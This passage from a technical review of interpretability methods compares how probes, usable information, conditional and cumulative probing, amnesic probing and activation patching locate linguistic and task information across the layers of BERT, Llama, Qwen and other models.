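Fayyaz and colleagues used description length because differences in norm had made them distrust mixing weights. They applied the online code to each layer of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, a transformer trained to detect which words in a text another network has replaced. All three models have 12 layers. The table gives the compression for dependencies.

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
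|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.99 | 12.75 | 15.25 | 11.06 | 8 |
| XLNet | 5.01 | 13.98 | 13.30 | 7.26 | 6 |
| ELECTRA | 6.35 | 11.75 | 16.15 | 13.62 | 8 |

XLNet's compression peaks at an earlier layer than the other models' and falls by about half by the top layer. ELECTRA's compression rises more slowly, and most of it remains at the top layer. On all five tasks compared, ELECTRA's best layer has the highest compression and XLNet's the lowest, although ELECTRA's lead over BERT on entities is only 16.88 to 16.87.

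To summarise each curve, Fayyaz and colleagues calculated a centre of gravity, using compression instead of the mixing weights. They conclude that XLNet encodes linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT does, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. For dependencies, the averages are about 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA. These are all close to 6, the value for a model with the same compression at every layer. Even a useless layer has a compression of about 1, and layer 0 has 5 or more here, so the average can't move far from the middle and is much less informative than the curves.

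The difference probably comes from what the models were trained to do. BERT and XLNet have to predict a particular word at the top layer, which may push out some of the information about context, while ELECTRA has to judge whether each word fits. Fine-tuning the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another also changed the curves. The top layer's compression for dependencies fell from 7.26 to 3.08 in XLNet, but only from 13.62 to 11.98 in ELECTRA. Which layer best encodes dependencies therefore depends on the particular trained model.

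### Usable information

Later layers can't contain new information about the input, yet probes often do better on them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with this by measuring only the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract. If $\mathcal{V}$ is that family, for example all linear probes, then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid h)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

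$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy, in bits per label, that any predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve from the hidden state $h$. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest for predictors that ignore the hidden state. Subtracting the first from the second gives the usable information. In practice, researchers estimate $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$ by training a probe and measuring its cross-entropy on held-out data.

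If the family contains every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information, which processing can't increase. With a smaller family, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which makes its content far easier to use.

A layer can make a property easier for a probe to predict without adding information about the input. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state at layer 3 are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property is "yes" when they have the same sign. Measured by log loss, a linear probe on these two numbers can do no better than predict a 50% chance of "yes" every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. If layer 4 multiplies them and stores the product as a third number, a linear probe can be right every time, and the usable information is 1 bit. A small neural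 network could have solved the task at layer 3, so the amount of usable information also depends on the family of probes.

Usable information doesn't depend on how quickly a probe learns. In the online code example, layers A and B would have about the same usable information if their probes stayed equally good with more data, but layer A has much higher compression. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, regard the two measures as complementary for this reason.

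### What a layer adds to the word itself

Researchers often measure what context contributes by subtracting the score at layer 0 from the score at a later layer. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can understate what the later layer adds. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so layer 0 already scores well. If a later layer encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words, the subtraction would give a negative result, even though the layer encodes exactly what layer 0 lacks.

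Conditional probing gives the probe both layers. It compares a probe on layer 0 joined to layer $\ell$ with a probe on layer 0 alone:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_\ell \to Y \mid h_0) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h_0) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h_0, h_\ell)$$

The later layer then gets credit only for what it adds, and loses nothing for what it has dropped. Hewitt and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a 12-layer variant of BERT, with linear probes. These are the gains over layer 0 for parts of speech, in bits per word:

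| Probe reads | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer alone | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| The layer joined to layer 0 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the gain falls by 20% when the probe is given the layer alone, but by only 3% when it is also given layer 0. Most of what the upper layers lose was therefore available from the word itself. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that a word's lexeme becomes harder to decode in later layers. Adding layer 0 reduced the decline for dependencies but didn't remove it, and had little effect for entities and sentiment.

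As in cumulative scoring, adding a layer sometimes made a probe slightly worse. For sentiment, the probe's cross-entropy was 0.545 bits with layer 4 alone and 0.549 bits with layers 0 and 4. Differences of a few thousandths of a bit are therefore within the error of the method. The table shows that part-of-speech information lasts into the top layers, but it does not show that layer 8 holds more of it than layer 4.

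### What a layer adds to the one before

If layer 4 works out a word's part of speech and the next eight layers simply pass it on, all of them will show a large gain over layer 0. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, wanted to find the layer where the information first becomes available. They joined each layer to the one just before it and measured the gain in accuracy:

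$$G_\ell = \text{Acc}(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell) - \text{Acc}(h_{\ell-1})$$

To compare tasks with different total gains, they set the negative gains to zero and divided each of the others by their sum:

$$\text{share}_\ell = \frac{\max(0, G_\ell)}{\sum_k \max(0, G_k)}$$

For example, suppose four layers have gains of 4, 2, −1 and 2 percentage points. The positive gains add up to 8, so the shares are 50%, 25%, 0% and 25%.

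Setting losses to zero means that random error in the upper layers can only add to the total gain. Suppose the first three layers of a 12-layer model together gain 2 points and the other nine gain nothing, but each measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The positive errors in those nine layers would add about 0.7 points on average, so the first three layers would seem to account for only about 74% of the gain instead of 100%. The problem is worst for tasks on which layer 0 already does well, because their real gains are small.

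### Results for seven languages

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested separate 12-layer BERT models for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They trained small neural networks as probes on labels from 1,000 sentences per language and averaged the accuracy over ten random seeds.

The researchers chose two pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair expected to need more processing than the other. In the first pair, the probe labelled parts of speech, and they scored it separately on words with their most frequent tag and words with a less frequent one (such as "walk" used as a noun, if it is usually a verb). In the second pair, the probe had to find either a word's parent, the word it attaches to in the sentence's grammatical structure, or its grandparent, the parent's parent. They expected less frequent tags and grandparents to emerge in later layers.

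The table gives the layer at which each measure was highest, averaged over the seven models.

| Measure | Most frequent tag | Less frequent tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the layer alone | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Gain when joined to layer 0 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Gain when joined to the previous layer | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Total readable information mostly peaked in the middle of the network, while the largest gains came in the first few layers. The first three of the 12 layers accounted for about 76% of the total gain for both kinds of part-of-speech tag, 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents, compared with 25% if all layers had gained equally. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most helpful features for these tasks are surprisingly shallow. The largest gains were also in the early layers under cumulative scoring on BERT, so this result doesn't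 depend on comparing only neighbouring layers.

The tasks often did not follow the expected order. Less frequent tags reached their highest accuracy later than the most frequent ones in all seven models, but their largest gain came earlier on average. Layer 1 accounted for 35% of the gain for less frequent tags and 24% for the most frequent ones. Accuracy on the most frequent tags was already high at layer 0, so their gains were small and their shares are less reliable. The earlier gain for less frequent tags therefore may not mean that BERT handles the harder cases first.

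Grandparents came slightly later than parents by share of the gain, but not in every language. In Hebrew, the first three layers had 51% of the gain for grandparents and 27% for parents. For parents, that share ranged from 27% in Hebrew to 79% in Czech. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the cause of the variation is unclear. Because of this variation, a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another, even if both have the same design.

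Joining layers took extra work but made little difference. Subtracting the accuracy of one layer from that of the next instead changed the shares by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, while the shares differed between tasks by an average of 11 to 17 points. The slope of an ordinary accuracy curve is therefore a reasonable substitute for a first look.

### What each measure can answer

In this invented example, a property becomes readable at layer 2, harder to read at layer 3, and easier again at layer 4. For simplicity, suppose that a probe on several layers does exactly as well as a probe on the best of those layers alone.

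| Layer | Accuracy alone | Gain when joined to layer 0 | Gain when joined to previous layer | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 86 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 78 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 85 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

Layer 4 gains 7 points over layer 3 but nothing over layers 0 to 3 together, because layer 2 was already better. Cumulative scoring therefore gives layer 4 a differential score of zero. Comparing it only with the previous layer counts the recovery from layer 3's drop as new information. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge this weakness, which arises because a residual stream can carry information past a layer where a probe can't read it.

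Both results are correct. Cumulative scoring shows when a property first became readable, while the 7 points may matter to someone studying what layer 4 does to the hidden state. The accuracy of each layer on its own is enough to choose one layer for a probe, in this case layer 2.

The measures also differ in cost. These are the numbers of probes needed for one task on a 12-layer model, counting layer 0 and using one random seed:

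| Measure | Question | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing weights | Which layers does one probe rely on when it has them all? | 1 |
| Description length, online code | How easily can a probe learn the property from this layer? | 130 |
| Gain when joined to layer 0 | What does this layer add to the word itself? | 13 |
| Gain when joined to the previous layer | What is readable here that wasn't one layer earlier? | 24 |
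| Cumulative scoring | What does this layer add to all the layers below it? | 13 |

Voita and Titov train ten probes per layer, 130 in all, on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, and so on up to 50%. Those portions add up to about 100%, so with the same number of passes through the data, a layer's ten probes take about as much computation as one ordinary probe. Every measure also requires running the model over the text once, which for a large model usually takes far more computation than fitting linear probes.

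### Use on large language models

Researchers have applied parts of this approach to large language models. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) uses linear probes to score each layer by usable information rather than accuracy, because accuracy depends partly on how well the probe can fit the data. Later work still uses description length. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies the online code to information about gender, but defines compression inversely, so lower values are better. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length to evaluate explanations of a model's answers.

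In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how usable information changes from one layer to the next without training a probe. They gave models a passage containing the answer to a question and, like Aoyama and Schneider, fed each layer's hidden state into the model's own output layer (the logit lens). In Llama models, usable information about the answer rose through part of the network, then levelled off or fell, and was generally higher in some intermediate layers than at the top.

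A more practical test gave a similar result. On CounterFact, a dataset where the passage can contradict what the model learned in training, Llama 2 7B gave the expected answer 54.3% of the time. Taking the answer from the best earlier layer raised this to 70.8%. But as with Aoyama and Schneider's results, a low value at an early layer may only mean that the output layer can't decode the answer from that layer.

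*How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes trained on each layer of Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens the model still has to write when answering school mathematics problems. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network, and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The largest gains came later than in the BERT models, perhaps because the length of an answer depends less on individual words. A probe on all the layers had a lower error than any single-layer probe. The researchers treat the location of these gains as dependent on the set-up, because they tested one model with one kind of probe and an earlier study had found layers 8 to 15 most informative.

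All these measures also depend on the data. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires estimating how much the studies' true effects differ. When Garg tested the models on noisier studies, the gain in variance explained from adding the hidden states to a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that a probe could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states captured about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop alone does not show that the model's representation got worse.

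The available gain is the same for every layer within one dataset, so it can't change which layer scores highest, but it matters when comparing tasks or datasets. Kunz and Kuhlmann's shares don't account for it, because they divide by the model's total gain rather than the available gain.

Layer 0 can also be too weak a baseline, because the rest of the text may reveal the answer. Garg checked published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. The probes scored 94% to 98%. A classifier given only short sequences of characters or words from the conversation scored 92% to 98%, and none of the probes was clearly better. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so a high score at some layer would be weak evidence that the model had inferred them there.

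Probes for whether a statement is true did much better against a text-only baseline when the wording changed. After training on number comparisons, the text-only classifier scored 49% on statements about Spanish–English translations, which is chance level, while the published probes reached 97%.

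## Whether the model uses information where a probe finds it

A peak in a plot of mixing weights can lead, in three steps, to a claim about how the model works:

1. The probe gives layer $k$ the largest weight, so layer $k$ holds the information best.
2. Layer $k$ holds the information best, so the model computed it there.
3. The model computed it there, so its output depends on it there.

Tenney and colleagues explicitly interpret a higher weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task. Anyone who says that BERT processes grammar before meaning is also assuming that the model uses the information in the layers where the probe finds it.

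All three steps can fail at once. In a hypothetical 24-layer model, layer 3 writes the subject's number (singular or plural) into the hidden state at one token. No later layer changes it, and only layer 8 reads it.

| Hidden state after layer | Probe accuracy | Computed here? | Does removing it here change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | chance | no | no |
| 3 | 100% | yes | yes |
| 4–7 | 100% | no | yes |
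| 8–24 | 100% | no | no |

A probe could predict a number without error and give layer 20 the largest weight even if layer 3 encodes the number at least as well, the model did not compute it at layer 20, and no later layer uses it.

### Where each step fails in real models

The first step fails whenever different layer weights can produce the same predictions, which can happen when hidden states differ in scale or largely repeat each other. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) shows that such weights can matter little even inside a model. In one of its language models, each of 12 upper layers reads a learned mixture of 12 lower levels. The first 11 lower levels supplied 44% to 61% of the mixtures by size, but replacing one upper layer's mixture with the last level alone raised the prediction error by at most 0.037 nats (about 0.05 bits) per token.

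The second step fails when a property enters early and later layers only carry it forward or make it easier to read. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question affects its later answers. The researchers took a conversation in which the model had answered "No" and replaced the hidden state at that word with the one "Yes" would have produced. Making this change at the embedding reproduced the whole effect of the answer. Making it at higher layers had less effect, because information from the original word had already reached later tokens. A probe might well do best on this token at some middle layer, even though no layer had to compute the answer, which was already in the text.

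*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clear counterexample for the third step. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count the objects in simple images. The model treats each small square of the image as a token and computes its answer from an extra token called CLS. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's hidden state no longer changed the answer. After the last layer, replacing it cannot change the answer, because the model's output depends only on CLS.

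### Removing a property and copying a hidden state

Two kinds of intervention can test the third step. The first removes a property from a hidden state and lets the model continue. If a linear probe has weights $w$, then

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

is the hidden state without its component along $w$. For example, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the product $w \cdot h$ is 2, so $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's reading $w \cdot h'$ is now zero for this and every other hidden state.

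After one probe's direction is removed from the hidden states, a new probe can often find the same property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats this until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The second intervention, patching, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Researchers might run the model on "The boy near the cars" and "The boys near the cars", then replace the hidden state at "boy" with the one at "boys" from the same layer. If the model now gives "go" a higher probability than "goes", the copied state was enough to change its prediction. Patching copies everything in the hidden state, so the two inputs should differ only in the property of interest.

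Neither method by itself shows where the model computed the property. In the invented model, both would have an effect from layer 3 to layer 7, although only layer 3 computed it. To test a layer's own contribution, researchers would have to patch only what that layer adds to the residual stream.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that a linear probe could read the number of nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer of BERT. By removing this information with INLP, they showed that BERT relies on it to choose the right verb form, and that the model encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. The information passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens. The probe scores were nearly flat across layers, so they did not show where this transfer happens.

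*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes similar results by Hao and Linzen. The information about grammatical number that BERT uses is concentrated at the subject in early layers, spread over several tokens in the middle layers, and concentrated at the verb in later layers. Describing where a model uses a property therefore requires specifying the token as well as the layer.

### Amnesic probing

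In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT-base needs six linguistic properties to predict words. In their first experiment, BERT's input had no masked words, and they edited only its top hidden states. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. Without removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
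|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, whereas always guessing the most common label would score only 59%. But removing them slightly improved word prediction, so the output did not depend on them at this point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them earlier. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt word prediction, though six are too few to say much about the true relationship.

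The evidence that BERT uses dependency information is weak. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions instead lowered accuracy nearly as much. Giving BERT the correct dependency labels and retraining its output layer raised accuracy only to 73.8%, compared with more than 92% for the other properties, which suggests that INLP had also removed other information.

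Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for dependencies and both sets of part-of-speech labels. In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property with INLP. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction for each label, calculated as the difference between the average hidden state for that label and the average for all the others.

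Mean projection removed at most 45 directions but still reduced the probe's accuracy to near or below that of always guessing the most common label. Word accuracy fell to 79.5% for dependencies, 65.4% for the 45 part-of-speech labels and 86.9% for the set of 12. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 0.3 points. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, reduced word accuracy less than mean projection did (to 86.8%, 71.0% and 90.2%). BERT therefore seems to use these properties, but much less than INLP suggested.

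Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time and then ran the layers above it. They measured how much more this lowered the accuracy of BERT's final word predictions than removing random directions did. When BERT could see all the words, the difference was largest at layer 11 both for the 12 part-of-speech labels (41 points) and for entities (31 points). A probe could predict part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer.

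BERT is trained mostly to predict hidden words, so the results for hidden words are more relevant to how it normally works. In those results, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although a probe could read it accurately only near the top layers. Entities mattered most at layer 4, the end of a phrase at layer 6, and the start of a phrase at layers 5 and 7.

Elazar and colleagues contrast the peak at layer 11 with the pipeline order, in which part of speech comes early. The two results are compatible because the expected layer shows where part of speech becomes readable, while removing that information shows where the output still depends on it.

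The peak at layer 11 may also reflect how well BERT can restore the information that was removed. With all the words visible, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, because those layers largely rebuilt the information. Removing it from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. When words were hidden, BERT was much worse at restoring what was removed from early layers. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers scored only 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label. In both settings, removal did a lot of harm where the layers above could not restore the property.

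### Comparing probe scores with interventions

Huang and Chang found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could read and what affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the total count from an object's token. But when they copied that token from an image with two objects into an image with one, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though both images had an object in that place. A probe could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers, presumably because later layers were still writing to it. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

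Other probes score perfectly or almost perfectly at every layer, so their highest score doesn't identify a meaningful best layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that a probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B scored 100% at all 32 layers, although an intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, such a probe scored at least 99.9% at every layer, but changing the hidden state along the candidate direction had no clear effect even at the most promising layer.

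*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares layers by how closely distances between hidden states follow the sizes of the numbers they represent. The match was best at layer 23, but changing the hidden state along the magnitude direction at that layer had only 1.22 times the effect of a control, compared with 4.07 times at layer 5. According to the paper, later layers might use magnitude in a non-linear form that this intervention would miss.

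Probing and patching sometimes point to the same layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines how a model responds to ways of writing associated with men or women. A probe did best at layer 5, and patching had its largest effect in layers 0 to 7. This supports probing less than it seems to, because replacing the activations in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the prompt, and we would expect that to have a large effect whatever the probe found. The effect also declined only gradually, from about 6.5 in the early layers to 5.4 at layer 22.

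Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, asked models who leaves in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". The answer is John, but picking the nearest name gives Mary. On sentences of this kind, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered 25% correctly, while a probe on its hidden states scored 90%. Lu and colleagues then patched in hidden states from other sentences and measured how much more often this corrected a wrong answer when the states came from a sentence the model had answered correctly than from one it had answered incorrectly.

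| Model | Best layer for the probe | Layer with the largest patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 |

They infer that instruction tuning causes the form of the information that the model uses to appear about ten layers later. The gap is large, but the experiment has several weaknesses. They began patching at the probe's best layer and moved upwards, so they couldn't have found an earlier peak, and the agreement in the base models is partly a result of this choice. There were only 24 sentences of this type. In every model except the largest, the probe's accuracy on these sentences fell by at least 30 points when the test verb was absent from the training data. Those probes had apparently learned which verbs go with which answer, so their best layer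 may just be a good one for recognising verbs.

Small models whose task is fully known allow a cleaner test. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. A probe could estimate how deeply each bracket was nested (with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions), but removing this information did not lower accuracy. Stopping the second layer's attention from reading the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random bracket lowered it by 1.4 points. In patching, restoring the output of the second layer's attention recovered accuracy completely.

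Further tests by Sharma and colleagues indicate that the directions a probe finds for depth and distance help determine where the model attends, so even here it would be too strong to call the information "unused".

A probe can also predict the right property from features that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state with a few features from a large set. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's prediction.

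### Reasoning states patched into direct answers

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had models solve school mathematics problems step by step and saved the hidden states in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They then asked for the answer alone and copied one saved state into the last token of the new prompt, at the same layer. LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the problems correctly without written reasoning or a copied state. For 99.5% of problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, often even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

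That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a solution of 170 tokens allows more than 2,700 patches. The success rate of individual patches is more informative, and no layer stands out as the location of the solution. The rate ranged from 18.2% at layer 5 to 32.7% at layer 17 for LLaMA, and from 24.4% at layer 7 to 35.3% at the last layer for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The patches may also work partly by making the model reason rather than by giving it the solution. Patches from verbs succeeded far more often than patches from numbers used in a calculation (41.8% vs. 13.2% for LLaMA), and patches from words tended to make the model write out its steps. When random vectors of the same length replaced successful patches, the model still gave the right answer in 20.7% of cases.

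The follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, has evidence on this. For each question, the researchers averaged the states whose patches had succeeded, subtracted half the average of those that had failed, and turned the prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. This raised LLaMA's accuracy on the same mathematics problems from 9% to 86%. A single direction averaged over all the questions raised it to 32%. That shared direction can't contain the answer to each problem, so part of the effect probably comes from making the model more likely to work through the steps, whatever the problem.

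The follow-up also allows a comparison by layer, which the table shows as averages over 25 tasks. The probe predicted whether patching a state would succeed. The intervention turned the prompt's hidden state towards the average of the question's successful states.

| Model | Layer | Probe AUROC | Accuracy after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.819 | 75% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 29 | 0.836 | 80% |
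| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 31 | 0.838 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23 | 0.795 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 0.796 | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27 | 0.794 | 85% |

For Qwen, the probe scores are practically equal, but accuracy after the intervention differs by nine points. For LLaMA, the layer with the best probe is not the best place to intervene.

Both papers show what effect a hidden state can have when researchers move it into another run, but this does not show that the model used the state in the original run. When a state from a failed solution leads to the right answer in another run, the model evidently did not make full use of it in the original.

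### Objects removed from boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a similar difference between two tokens. Their models were given descriptions of objects in numbered boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then had to list what was in a box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes detected the jar's removal at both the word "jar" and the box number, slightly better at the box number. Tang and colleagues then erased this information from one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar as still in the box, but erasing it at the box number did not.

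The method can work at box numbers. When an instruction put a new object into a box, erasing the information at the box number made the model leave the object out. The failure for removed objects is therefore more likely to mean that the model doesn't use the information at that token.

Tang and colleagues then made a prediction that didn't depend on the probes. If the model marks an object as removed without regard to the box, it should make mistakes when the instruction names the wrong box. They told the models that a hat was in Box 3, then to remove the hat from Box 0. CodeLlama wrongly omitted the hat from the contents of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark at the object's token corrected 66% and 59% of these mistakes, respectively. A probe at the box number would have suggested the wrong mechanism, no matter how it combined the layers.

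### What interventions can miss

The model may use a property even if removing it has no effect. Other tokens may hold a copy, the model may use a non-linear form that a linear method doesn't remove, or later layers may compensate for the loss, a kind of self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes. Removing the property from several layers and tokens at once makes repair harder, but it also does more damage to other information.

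An intervention can also have an effect only because it creates a hidden state that the model would never produce. Lu and colleagues saw this when they added a probe's direction to the hidden states. Moderate amounts changed none of the answers they were tracking, while large amounts pushed the model towards an option based on its position. *The Hydra Effect* replaces a layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, rather than with zeros, to stay closer to normal activity. But even patching in states that the model did produce can create an unnatural mixture, such as when one token's state comes from an image of two objects and the rest come from an image of one.

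### Testing mixing weights against causal importance

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a probe's mixing weights predict the effect of interventions. In the closest work, *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) studied a language model that has its own mixing weights. Each attention and feed-forward step takes as input a softmax-weighted sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. Javadov set the weight of one source at a time to zero, rescaled the others, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell on 200 simple retrieval questions.

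| Source | Weight in attention | Drop | Weight in feed-forward | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either case. In the feed-forward steps, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current block but five times its effect. Javadov calls this a sharp dissociation, which is fair for the top source. But the rankings by weight and by effect differ only in the order of the top two sources, so their rank correlation is 0.8 in both cases. This is weak evidence either way, because it comes from four sources in one small model that answered 54% of four-choice questions correctly. There is less reason to expect a probe's weights to reflect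 use than to expect it of these weights, because the model never takes the probe's mix as input.

Subject–verb agreement could be used to test whether a model uses information at the layers where a probe finds it, since the choice between "goes" and "go" depends on the subject's number. Researchers would normalise the hidden states at the subject, train a scalar mix to predict its number, and average the mixing weights over many random seeds. They would then use mean projection or LEACE to remove number information from the same token, one layer at a time, and compare the drop in agreement accuracy with the drop from removing random directions. Patching between sentences that differ only in the subject's number would provide a second measure of each layer's effect. If the mixing weights predict causal importance, the layers with the most weight should show the largest effects.

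Testing one property in one model would not be enough, because neighbouring layers give similar results and two smooth curves can match by chance. The test would need many properties, each with a task that depends on it. A useful control is to swap the weights between properties. If the weights for tense predict the effects of removing information about grammatical number as well as the weights for number do, the weights only reflect a general pattern of depth. The weights should also predict these effects better than the scores of single-layer probes do, or there is no reason to use them for this purpose.

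Lasri and colleagues' results suggest that the probe's layer weights would be a poor guide to where BERT uses a noun's grammatical number. A probe can read number from the noun at every layer, but that information has reached the verb by about layer 8. Nothing in the probe's training would favour the layers before that point over the later ones.
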